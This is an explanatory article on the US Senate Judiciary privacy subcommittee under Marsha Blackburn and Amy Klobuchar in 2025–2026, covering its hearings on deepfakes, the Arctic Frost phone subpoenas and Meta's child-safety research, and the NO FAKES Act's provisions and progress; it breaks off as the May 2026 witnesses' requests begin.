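# The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law under Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, 2025–2026

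## What is this subcommittee, and who has led it since 2025?

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is one of seven subcommittees of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. It has eleven seats and oversees how companies handle personal information and how new technologies affect privacy. In 2023 and 2024 it held some of the best-known American hearings on artificial intelligence. From February 2025 its chair (the majority-party senator who leads it) was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and its ranking member (the senior senator from the minority party) was Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. They spent most of their time on children's safety online, personal data and deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered audio, images or video that make a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Both were elected governor on 3 November 2026 and are due to leave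 the Senate in January 2027.

### What a subcommittee can do

The subcommittee mostly holds hearings. The chair picks a subject and invites witnesses, and senators question them on the record. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027), a hearing normally needs only seven days' public notice, and one senator is a quorum for taking sworn testimony. Any member of the full committee may sit in, but only the subcommittee's members may vote.

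Senators also write to companies. In September 2025, for example, Blackburn wrote to PimEyes, which runs a search engine for faces. Her office said she did so after reports that activists had used it to identify federal immigration officers. Senators don't need anyone's permission to send such a letter, but the company has no legal duty to answer it.

As subcommittee chair, Blackburn could not issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Under rule IX, that power belongs to the chair of the full committee, who in this Congress was Chuck Grassley, Republican of Iowa. He needed either the agreement of the full committee's ranking member, Dick Durbin, Democrat of Illinois, or a committee vote. Most Senate committees have a similar check. *Democrats Flip the Senate*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, identifies two exceptions, the Homeland Security and Governmental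 Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose chairs can issue subpoenas on their own after notifying the ranking member.

Most legislative work also happens outside the subcommittee. The full committee's chair can refer a bill to a subcommittee, which can vote to send it back up. Normally, though, a bill advances at the full committee's markup, where the committee amends it and votes on whether to send it to the whole Senate. Any one member can delay the bill there until the next meeting or for a week, whichever is later. To send the bill to the Senate, a majority of the committee must be physically present, and a majority of those present must vote yes. The bill then needs floor time and passes the Senate either by a recorded vote or by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, before going to the House. A subcommittee hearing on a bill therefore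 does not advance it, though the hearing can put testimony on the record, embarrass a company, and may shift some votes among the senators who decide later.

### History and jurisdiction

Patrick Leahy of Vermont, then chair of the Judiciary Committee, created the subcommittee in 2011 and made Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, its first chair. The ClickZ headline *New Senate Privacy Group to Focus on Behavioral Ads, Facebook* fairly summarizes what people expected of it. The committee dropped the subcommittee at the start of 2019 and revived it in 2021.

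Its formal remit still reads like a document of those early years. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Privacy, Technology and the Law*, a web page from Franken's time as chair, sets out five heads of jurisdiction:

- oversight of the laws on how private companies collect, protect, use and spread commercial information, including targeted advertising and social networks
- enforcement of commercial privacy law
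- private-sector technology that protects privacy or improves transparency
- standards for handling personally identifiable commercial information
- "privacy implications of new or emerging technologies"

The subcommittee's list of subjects does not mention AI, but the last item is broad enough to cover nearly any computing issue that can be described as a privacy problem. Voice cloning fits that description reasonably well. In 2023 the subcommittee also took up the question of whether very capable AI models are dangerous, although that is harder to describe as a privacy problem.

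The boundaries between the Judiciary subcommittees are loose in practice, and which one takes up a subject depends a good deal on which chair wants it. The Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held a hearing on companies that use AI and personal data to set individual prices (Fox News, *Senate panel examines impact of AI surveillance pricing on consumers*), although commercial use of personal information is the first item in the privacy subcommittee's remit. In September 2026 the crime subcommittee also held a hearing on Flock's network of AI-driven cameras (News From The States, *Flock surveillance cameras raise constitutional questions, bipartisan US senators say*, 2026). The crime subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley of Missouri, was the senior Republican on the privacy subcommittee until the end of 2024.

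### The members

Grassley and Durbin announced the subcommittee assignments on 3 February 2025. Republicans, who held the Senate majority, took six of the eleven seats, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress*. The Republican members were Blackburn, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, John Cornyn of Texas, Hawley, John Kennedy of Louisiana and Ashley Moody of Florida. The Democratic members were Klobuchar, Chris Coons of Delaware, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff of California. Graham died in July 2026, and Sivak (2026) covered the effect on the full committee in *Mike Lee says Judiciary chairmanship 'hard to turn down'*.

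In 2023 and 2024, Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its ranking member, while Blackburn and Klobuchar were ordinary members. In 2025, Blackburn became chair and Klobuchar became ranking member, while Blumenthal and Hawley stayed on as ordinary members.

Blackburn came to the job with a long record on consumer privacy. In the House, she took part in hearings on the subject in 2011 and introduced a bill in 2015 to make companies secure personal data and tell customers about breaches. In the Senate, she proposed the BROWSER Act, which would require communications and technology companies to get users' consent before collecting sensitive data and bar them from refusing service to people who said no. She and Blumenthal wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to guard minors against specified harms. During this period she also chaired the Senate Commerce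 Committee's Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy. She could pursue much the same subjects there, so not all of her work on technology in these years was done through the Judiciary subcommittee.

Klobuchar's technology work has leaned towards competition law. With Grassley she sponsors the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products, misusing data from the businesses that sell through them, or blocking users from moving their data elsewhere. The sponsors reintroduced it in June 2026, according to the i2Coalition's *Internet Infrastructure Policy Brief* (2026). Klobuchar and Blackburn had worked together before leading the subcommittee. In April 2019, a few months after Blackburn entered the Senate, they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Facebook and Google over privacy, data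 security and antitrust. Both also sponsor the NO FAKES Act, which would give each person a federal right over realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or likeness. When she became ranking member, Klobuchar mentioned this shared history and promised to "work across the aisle" (Senator Klobuchar's office, *Klobuchar Statement on the Privacy, Technology, and the Law Subcommittee*).

### The hearings

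Five hearings are known from the Blackburn–Klobuchar period, three in 2025 and two in 2026. POPVOX's *Judiciary*, a tracker of congressional records, lists the 2025 hearings among the committee's published hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee has official pages for the 2026 hearings, the later of which is *From the Courtroom to Congress* (2026).

| Date | Title | Subject and witnesses |
|---|---|---|
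| 21 May 2025 | The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly: AI-Generated Deepfakes in 2025 | Deepfakes, voice clones and the case for the NO FAKES Act |
| 30 July 2025 | Protecting the Virtual You: Safeguarding Americans' Online Data | A national privacy law; five witnesses from business groups, policy organisations and a university |
| 9 September 2025 | Hidden Harms: Examining Whistleblower Allegations that Meta Buried Child Safety Research | Child safety at Meta; two former Meta researchers |
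| 10 February 2026 | Arctic Frost Accountability: Oversight of Telecommunications Carriers' Responses to Jack Smith's Witch Hunt | Phone records of members of Congress; lawyers for three carriers and two former prosecutors |
| 13 May 2026 | From the Courtroom to Congress | Court verdicts against social media companies, and the case they make for a federal law on children's safety; two parents, an attorney and a law professor |

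Only the first of the five hearings has AI in its title. All but the February 2026 hearing were about what technology companies do to the people who use their products, and the chair and ranking member largely agreed on those subjects.

### Arctic Frost

Arctic Frost was the FBI's code name for its investigation of Donald Trump's alleged interference in the 2020 election. Special counsel Jack Smith later led the investigation. In 2022 and 2023, his office subpoenaed phone companies for toll records, which show the numbers a phone called or received calls from and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Some of the phones belonged to members of Congress. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Demands Answers from Telecom Companies* (2026), Grassley counted 84 subpoenas to Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, ten of them for the records of 20 current or former Republican members.

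Republicans objected to the subpoenas on constitutional and contractual grounds. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects the legislative work of members of Congress from interference by the executive branch. Grassley said Smith's team had received warnings that the subpoenas might violate the clause, and that court orders forbidding the carriers to tell anyone left the members no chance to object. Several senators learned of the subpoenas only from Grassley's inquiry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Grassley says secret subpoenas for lawmakers' call logs undercut congressional protections*. Blackburn called the affair "the worst weaponization of government in American history" in her office's *Blackburn Presses Phone Company Executives on Complicity in Jack Smith's Witch Hunt* (2026).

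The contractual part concerned only Verizon. Grassley said a 2022 contract required the company to notify the Senate Sergeant at Arms, the chamber's chief security and administrative officer, whenever a subpoena involved a Senate line. A May 2023 subpoena covered two of these lines, Ted Cruz's and Graham's, and Verizon did not notify the office.

All three carriers answered that they had followed the law. AT&T's general counsel, David McAtee, explained in *Testimony of David R. McAtee II* (2026) that the Stored Communications Act requires a carrier to comply when the Justice Department issues a grand jury subpoena for records of this kind. The prosecutor does not need a judge's approval or have to give a reason, and a carrier that refuses risks contempt and fines. AT&T receives more than 1,000 legal demands a day and rejects or does not answer about a third of them, in whole or in part.

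In May 2023 AT&T's lawyers noticed that a subpoena from Smith covered the campaign accounts of two sitting members of Congress, and asked his office in writing how the Speech or Debate Clause applied. The office never replied and did not pursue the subpoena, so AT&T handed over nothing. This weakens the argument that the carriers had no choice, since AT&T avoided producing the records by asking one question. But it could ask only because it had recognised the accounts. Two subpoenas from January 2023 listed only phone numbers, for personal accounts under very common names, and AT&T complied without knowing whose records it was producing. It at first told the committee that it had produced no member's records, and corrected this in November 2025.

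Verizon conceded more. In *Testimony of Chris Miller* (2026), the company's lawyer described one subpoena for records of 12 phone numbers from 4 to 7 January 2021. The subpoena contained no names, and Verizon had no procedure for identifying a member's number. Miller's written testimony did not mention the notification contract. When Blackburn asked why Verizon had not queried the subpoena as AT&T had, Miller said only that AT&T's was "a good catch". Verizon now promises to have senior leaders review any request about a member, confirm with investigators that they mean to seek a member's records, and notify the member, going to court if a secrecy order forbids it.

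Democrats questioned why the hearing was taking place more than they defended the carriers. They pointed out that toll records do not include the content of communications and that Smith had obtained these lawfully in a criminal investigation, according to *Senate GOP Expands 'Arctic Frost' Probe Into Ex-Special Counsel Jack Smith* (2026). Dan Schwager, a former corruption prosecutor, testified in *Arctic Frost Accountability* (2026) that such requests and their accompanying secrecy orders are common in complex cases and do not imply wrongdoing by the phone's owner or the investigator. Durbin got Miller to confirm that Verizon had complied with the law at the time. Durbin wanted Smith to testify in public under oath, as Smith had offered to do, and his office's *Durbin Questions Telecommunication Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing On Arctic Frost* (2026) called the hearing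 the first of a "wasteful series" of eight.

The two sides largely agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether a lawful procedure becomes an abuse when its targets are legislators. The three phone company lawyers could not settle that question. Congress had extended the existing protection for official Senate lines to members' personal and campaign phones, then repealed the extension about a week before the hearing. In its place, the carriers offered voluntary promises. Miller described Verizon's new process as an agreement with the Sergeant at Arms, not a change in the law. Verizon later admitted that it had left an Arctic Frost subpoena out of an earlier search for the committee and blamed "human error", according to Creitz in *Jack Smith's Senate phone records probe turns to Verizon's handling of subpoenas*.

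The episode also shows how much the full committee can shape a subcommittee's agenda. Grassley authorised the series as chair of the full committee, and he and Durbin both took part in the hearing, although neither belongs to the subcommittee. The hearing was about the government's access to private records, which is at the edge of the subcommittee's remit because that remit focuses on commercial data.

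### Who comes next

Klobuchar won Minnesota's governorship with about 55 percent of the vote to Republican Lisa Demuth's 42. In Tennessee's much closer race, Blackburn took 45.5 percent to Democrat Jerri Green's 43, and an independent took 9.3, as Skinner reported in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (2026).

The governors of Minnesota and Tennessee appoint people to vacant Senate seats, so Klobuchar and Blackburn can each choose her own successor if she times her resignation right. Klobuchar takes office on 4 January 2027. Her appointee will serve until a special election in November 2027, whose winner holds the seat until January 2031, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota's next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). She has indicated that she will appoint her successor herself, though a political scientist quoted in Skinner's *Amy Klobuchar exits Senate* (2026)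 thought she might leave the choice to the outgoing governor, Tim Walz, to avoid criticism. Blackburn also wants to pick her own replacement, according to Rau's *Sen. Marsha Blackburn could appoint her own replacement in the Senate* (2026). In *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement*, Motycka expected her to resign moments before her inauguration on 16 January. Her appointee will serve until the election of November 2028.

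These appointments fill the Senate seats but not the two subcommittee posts. Democrats won the Senate majority in the same elections, so a Democrat will chair the subcommittee in the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January. Klobuchar would have been the obvious choice had she stayed. The remaining Democratic members are Coons, Blumenthal, Padilla and Schiff, and Blumenthal has chaired the subcommittee before. The next chair need not be one of them, because under the committee's current rules seniority on a subcommittee does not necessarily count when its chair changes, and the committee can rewrite those rules in January.

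The full committee's leadership is changing too. Durbin is retiring, and Jenner & Block names Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island as the likely chair. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the long list of technology investigations that Democrats have already announced. Unless the committee changes rule IX, any subpoena for a hearing of this subcommittee will need the approval of the full committee's chair, plus either the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote.

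## What has it done about deepfakes and digital replicas?

The subcommittee held its first hearing of the Congress on deepfakes, and its two leaders used the hearing to build support for the NO FAKES Act. The bill later cleared the full Judiciary Committee without opposition, then stalled on the Senate floor. The only major deepfake law of this period, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers intimate images. Klobuchar sponsored it with Ted Cruz of Texas, and it did not go through the subcommittee.

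### The hearing of 21 May 2025

Four of the five witnesses endorsed the NO FAKES Act, and the fifth did not oppose it. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), is therefore better evidence of the harm deepfakes do than of whether this bill is the right way to address it.

Martina McBride, a country singer who has sold more than 23 million albums, talked more about trust than about income. She thought lost earnings were more of a worry for younger artists. She described a fan who sold their house and sent the money to an impostor they believed was her. McBride did not say whether the impostor used AI, and such scams worked before voice cloning. Mitch Glazier, who runs the Recording Industry Association of America, the record labels' trade group, argued that the music business sells authentic voices and that Congress has a short time to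 act before investors put their money into tools that copy them.

Christen Price, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, testified that 98 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic and that 99 percent of the people targeted are women. She supported the NO FAKES Act because it would let victims sue, which she expected to deter people more than criminal law alone would.

Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports gave the most concrete evidence. His organisation had tested whether it could use six voice-cloning services to clone a voice from a public recording. Four had no reasonable technical check that the speaker had agreed, and the customer only had to tick a box. The other two required the speaker to read out a script. Most of the remedies Brookman proposed were not part of the NO FAKES Act: more staff for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), duties on the developers of cloning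 tools, labels on synthetic content and protection for whistleblowers.

Suzana Carlos, YouTube's head of music policy, supported the bill on Google's behalf. YouTube already let people request the removal of unauthorised copies of their voice or face, and she wanted one legal framework in place of a "patchwork" of inconsistent ones. Price and Brookman were more protective of state law, and both criticised a proposal, then in the House budget bill, to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Blackburn partly agreed, saying Congress could not suspend laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects voices and likenesses, until it had passed a federal replacement.

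Josh Hawley was the only hostile questioner. He cited a Forbes report that YouTube had promoted more than 100 videos showcasing deepfake pornography, some with instructions for making it, and asked how much the company had earned from them. Carlos answered that her field was music policy and promised to follow up. She also could not tell Blackburn whether YouTube takes hours or days to act on a removal request. She confirmed that YouTube provides data for training Google's AI "in accordance with our agreements". The NO FAKES Act would not change that, because it covers publishing replicas and supplying tools built to make them, but not training data.

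### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act two days before the hearing. The act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or computer-generated. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

The law gave platforms a year to prepare. Since May 2026, they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces these requirements. Brookman had testified that the agency had about 1,200 people to cover the entire economy, down from about 1,700 at one time, and that its chairman expected further cuts.

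A single senator blocked the Cruz–Klobuchar bill in 2024. Cruz asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked*. The Senate had already passed Klobuchar's SHIELD Act, which dealt with the sharing of private sexual images, but the Cruz–Klobuchar bill also covered AI fabrications, according to The Hill's *Cruz gets heated after Booker blocks deepfake revenge porn bill*. The Senate passed the bill early in 2025, but it then ran into trouble in the House. Klobuchar told the May hearing that she had raised it with Trump and the First Lady at the inaugural lunch, and that the First Lady had then backed it.

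### The deepfake of Klobuchar

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover a fake that is neither sexual nor an obvious fraud, and Klobuchar soon became the subject of such a fake. Someone altered footage of her speaking at the subcommittee's July 2025 hearing on personal data so that she appeared to make vulgar remarks about a jeans advertisement featuring the actress Sydney Sweeney.

Klobuchar described the episode in a New York Times essay that August. TikTok removed the video, and Meta labelled it as AI-made. X did neither and suggested she try to get a Community Note, a correction written and rated by users. She concluded that voluntary policies were not enough and that Congress should pass the NO FAKES Act.

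Klobuchar also has a bill to protect candidates, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, with Hawley among its sponsors. It would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-made audio or images of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could sue, and news reporting, satire and parody would be exempt. The Senate Rules Committee approved an earlier version in May 2024, but the bill has not become law. The subcommittee can't advance it, and at the May hearing Klobuchar said the subject of democracy was for "a different Committee". Because the bill covers only federal races, it would not have protected her or Blackburn as candidates for governor.

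### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, would give every individual a property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A digital replica is a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. It can show something the person never did, or be a real recording whose fundamental character someone has materially altered. The Klobuchar video was an altered recording. A human impressionist's performance is not a digital replica because it is not computer-generated.

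People could not sell the right while alive, but they could license it. A licence for a living adult could last at most ten years and would have to be in writing, be signed by the person, and give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for a minor could last at most five years, would end when the minor turned 18, and would need a court's approval. Union agreements that address digital replicas would be exempt from these rules.

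After death, the right passes to the heirs for ten years. They can renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they file a notice with the Copyright Office and show that someone has made authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. The committee amended the bill so that an old recording or film counts as such use if it is commercially available. The heirs of a singer whose albums stay on streaming services would therefore have to do little more than file the notice.

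Making an unauthorised replica available to the public creates liability. So does distributing a product or service that is built mainly to replicate "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without permission, or is marketed for that purpose. A voice-cloning service that works on any voice would probably not be liable, and the services Consumer Reports tested appear to be of this kind.

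The bill exempts replicas used in news, public affairs and sports coverage, in documentaries and biographical works that are not presented as authentic recordings, and in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". It also exempts fleeting or negligible uses. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit material. Labelling a replica as AI-made is not a defence, so Meta's label on the Klobuchar video would not have been enough if the video fell outside the exceptions.

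The NO FAKES bill would also count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, which protects platforms from most lawsuits over their users' posts. That protection doesn't cover intellectual property claims, so platforms could not use it against a claim under the bill.

The bill would mostly stop the patchwork of state laws that Carlos complained about from growing, but would not eliminate it. It would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except those that already existed on 2 January 2025, so the ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, would survive. States could also keep existing laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas and pass new ones.

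### A worked example

Suppose a user clones a singer's voice, makes a new song with it and posts the song on a video platform without her permission.

1. The singer, or a record label with an exclusive contract for her recordings, sends a notice to the agent whom the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice identifies her and the post, and states a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies. Until it arrives, the platform is not liable, unless it has received a court order or deliberately avoided finding out.
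2. The platform removes the song "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". There is no deadline in hours. It tells both sides what it has done.
3. The platform also removes later uploads that match the song's digital fingerprint, a code unique to that piece of material. This duty does not reach copies that were already online, which need notices of their own, and an altered version might not match.
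4. The user can accept the removal or send a counter-notice, for example claiming parody. This requires a signature made in front of a notary, contact details, and a statement under penalty of perjury. The platform may then restore the song after at least 14 days, unless the singer or her label has sued.
5. If the singer does not know who the user is, she can ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify them. The clerk must issue it if the papers are in order.
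6. If she sues and wins, the user owes $5,000 for the song, or her actual losses plus the user's profits if that is more. The court also awards her reasonable legal fees, and can add punitive damages for wilful conduct.

A platform that followed these steps would owe nothing. If it ignored the notice but had otherwise made a good-faith effort to carry out its duties, it would owe at least $25,000. Without that effort, it would owe $5,000 for each unauthorised display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. A song would reach that maximum after 150 violations, which could take minutes if a court counted every play as one.

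### How the bill changed

The 2026 bill was the fourth version in about three years, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The version before the subcommittee in May 2025 was S. 1367, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025). Most of the basic design, including the amounts of damages, has stayed the same. The main changes concern people and institutions that might face a mistaken or unfair claim.

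| Issue | S. 1367 (April 2025) | S. 4591 (as amended in June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a post restored | The user must sue the sender of the notice within 14 days | The user sends a counter-notice, and the claimant must sue to keep the post down |
| What a notice must state | The replica is unauthorised | The replica is unauthorised and no exception applies |
| Platform has no registered agent | Proof that it made no good-faith effort | A presumption to that effect, after a 90-day grace period |
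| Libraries, archives and universities | No specific exemption | Nonprofit institutions exempt, with conditions |
| Publishers that are not online services | Liable if they knew the replica was unauthorised | Not liable if they remove it promptly on learning of it |
| Chance resemblance to a real person | No specific defence | A defence if the person is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value |

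The first change matters most. Under the 2025 bill, a comedian whose parody a platform had wrongly removed would have had to sue in federal court to get it back, and few would have bothered. Now the comedian needs a notary instead, and the person who complained bears the cost of going to court. The platform may restore the parody but still does not have to.

### The objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill outright. Trendacosta (2026) argued in *Tell Congress*, shortly before the committee vote, that it would add another layer of internet censorship and fail to target the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Cruz is worried about political speech and comedy, and asked whether the law might apply to the AI-made images that Trump shares or to satire from sites such as The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and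 was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline.

The exceptions for satire and parody resolve much of this in court, but they help less when a notice arrives and the platform must decide whether a video is "bona fide" satire. Whoever made the Klobuchar fake could have claimed that it was. A platform that keeps such a video up owes damages if a court disagrees, while the bill sets no penalty for removing lawful speech. A platform owes only actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. But a realistic satirical deepfake is a digital replica, so this limit appears not to apply in the hardest cases.

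Chris Coons of Delaware, the bill's lead sponsor, asked Carlos about over-removal at the May 2025 hearing. She said the exceptions were one reason YouTube had felt comfortable endorsing the bill. The bill's stronger safeguards are the counter-notice and a penalty of at least $25,000 for a notice that knowingly misrepresents the facts, which includes failing to consider the exceptions in good faith. The penalty should discourage careless complaints from record labels and other large organisations. It may do little for anonymous users, who have to give their name and address to the person who complained in order to defend a post. Fourteen days is also a long time for a political video to be offline just before an election.

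Critics of such bills also worry that platforms will have to monitor everything their users post. The sponsors have the stronger case on this point, because the bill disclaims any general duty to monitor and its fingerprint rule applies only to material that someone has already reported. Still, platforms would have to check new uploads against a list to find matches. YouTube has used a matching system called Content ID for copyright since 2007. Coons argued that if Google could handle the bill's obligations, other platforms could too, but a small site without such a system would have much more to build.

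### From the committee to the Senate floor

Sixteen senators, including half of the Judiciary Committee's 22 members, introduced S. 4591 on 20 May 2026. On 18 June the committee sent it to the full Senate by a unanimous voice vote, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. A voice vote doesn't record how each senator voted, but no one on the committee, which includes Cruz, opposed the bill.

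In June, Blackburn's spokesperson said the senator was also negotiating with the White House on a package that would combine the bill with the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and limited preemption of state AI laws, the news syndicator ArcaMax reported. Over the summer, Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

With the package stuck, Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act on its own by unanimous consent on 30 September 2026. Cruz objected. He cited free speech, said the bill was not ready and offered to keep working on it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. Coons replied that the bill had been through hearings, technical advice and markups and was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

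Cruz's constitutional concern is legitimate, and the bill's text leaves part of it unresolved. But free speech may not be his only reason for objecting. He had let the same bill through committee three months earlier, and Raw Story describes the objection as part of a long feud between him and Blackburn over AI regulation.

His objection blocked only the faster way to pass the bill, which has been on the Senate's calendar since 24 June and could still pass by a recorded vote. The House would also have to pass it before the Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, supporters would have to reintroduce it without three of its four original Senate sponsors: Blackburn and Klobuchar, who won their elections for governor in November, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who did not run for re-election.

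## What has it done about children's safety and personal data online?

The subcommittee held one hearing on personal data, in July 2025, and two on children's safety, in September 2025 and May 2026. None led directly to a law. The two on children's safety put sworn testimony and internal company documents on the record, which Blackburn and Klobuchar used to argue for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The Senate had passed the bill 91–3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House.

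### What the Meta researchers alleged

On 9 September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality (VR). A VR headset covers the user's eyes and ears, and other people in the simulated space, usually strangers, can surround the user and talk to them. Savage said this makes harassment feel far more real than it does on a phone.

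Sattizahn's most serious claim concerned research in Germany, where Meta resumed headset sales in 2022. *Hidden Harms* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, contains his account of a visit his team made to a family there. A boy told them that someone in VR had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine, and asked for nude photos. Sattizahn said Meta tried to stop the questioning and later told the team to delete its notes and recordings. He testified under oath, but if his account is true, no recording remains to check it against.

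Sattizahn also said that a finding could disappear without an order to destroy it. Researchers had to delete their raw data within 90 days to protect participants' privacy, and after that no record remained of a finding that a lawyer had cut from the report. He said Meta's lawyers told him dozens of times that such data was too risky to keep, because an outside audit could show that the company knew about the harm.

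Meta had a legal reason not to learn its users' ages. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13. Savage had proposed Project Horton, a study of how to establish users' ages in VR. She said that Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, and that the company then cancelled it without explanation. She believed that only Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could have overruled that officer, and that accurate ages would have forced Meta to close a damaging number of accounts. She knew about the cancellation first-hand but inferred who ordered it and why.

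The best documentary evidence was also about age. Richard Blumenthal read out messages, published by the Washington Post, in which a Meta lawyer advised wording questions so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13". The lawyer had also said that researchers could not destroy answers they had already collected. The messages are therefore better evidence that Meta avoided learning about children than that it deleted what it had learned.

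At the hearing, Savage estimated that most of the people she met in VR were audibly under 13, and Hawley restated this as a majority of all Meta's VR users. Savage also estimated that any child in a social VR space would come across something very inappropriate. She said she could not give a measured percentage because Meta had not let her do the research.

Sattizahn (2025) reported survey data in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* showing that 44 percent of VR users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks. The most common was rudeness, at 39 percent, while 14 percent reported physical sexual advances. The survey covered adults as well as minors, so these figures do not show how often children are harmed. He said Meta later removed the questions about psychological harm.

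### Meta's reply and the senators' letter

No one from Meta testified. In a statement to Roll Call (*Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms*), the company called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies in its VR division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety and well-being.

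This answers only part of the allegation. The researchers said lawyers had blocked and edited particular studies, which could be true no matter how many studies Meta approved. Releasing the studies and their drafts would be a better test.

Ten senators, five from each party, asked Meta for much of that material on 17 September. Their letter, quoted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), demanded all of Meta's internal research on safety risks and on users under 13, its procedures for reviewing research, and evidence on whether its parental tools work. It cited an internal survey in which only 2 percent of parents had turned on Instagram's parental tools.

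Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley were already conducting a related investigation of Meta. In May 2026, Grassley said that they had sent the company another letter in March and that it had still not fully complied with their demands. Only Grassley could have started the process of issuing a subpoena.

### The verdicts

Lawsuits were more effective at getting documents out of Meta. The hearing of 13 May 2026 followed two jury verdicts that March, in New Mexico and Los Angeles. One witness, Rachel Lanier, had helped win the Los Angeles case.

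The plaintiff in that case, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube, which Google owns, was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

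New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta under a consumer protection law. The jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services. The verdict led to a $375 million judgment. In August, the judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to reduce addictive features, improve age checks and limit the time people under 17 spend on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

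Rachel Lanier brought the Los Angeles trial exhibits to the subcommittee. According to *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026), Meta estimated that more than four million children under 13 were on Instagram in 2015, about 30 percent of all American 10- to 12-year-olds. In a February 2020 email, an employee called it "just indefensible" to say that Meta barred under-13s when it had no way of enforcing the rule. In a 2016 YouTube presentation, the team's stated aim was to make an app that was "Addictive".

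These documents are stronger evidence than the September estimates because the companies wrote them and had to produce them in court. But Lanier represents the plaintiff, and some of her interpretations are open to question. She concluded that Instagram's design defeats parents, citing a Meta study which found that teenagers whose parents monitored their accounts spent more time on the platform. An equally likely explanation is that parents start monitoring when they see a problem.

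Blackburn went further and accused Zuckerberg of lying to Congress. *Blackburn Lays Bare Zuckerberg's 'Litany of Lies' to the American People* (2026), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, contrasts his 2024 testimony that Meta did not allow under-13s with the four million estimate. He had also said that Meta removes the ones it finds, but that is a weak assurance if the company does not look hard for them. Neither jury was deciding whether he had lied to Congress.

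### What the May witnesses wanted

All four witnesses wanted Congress to act, and none spoke for the platforms or for free-speech groups. Their main target was Section 230, the platforms' legal shield. Lennett (2026), in *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*, published a transcript of what they asked for:

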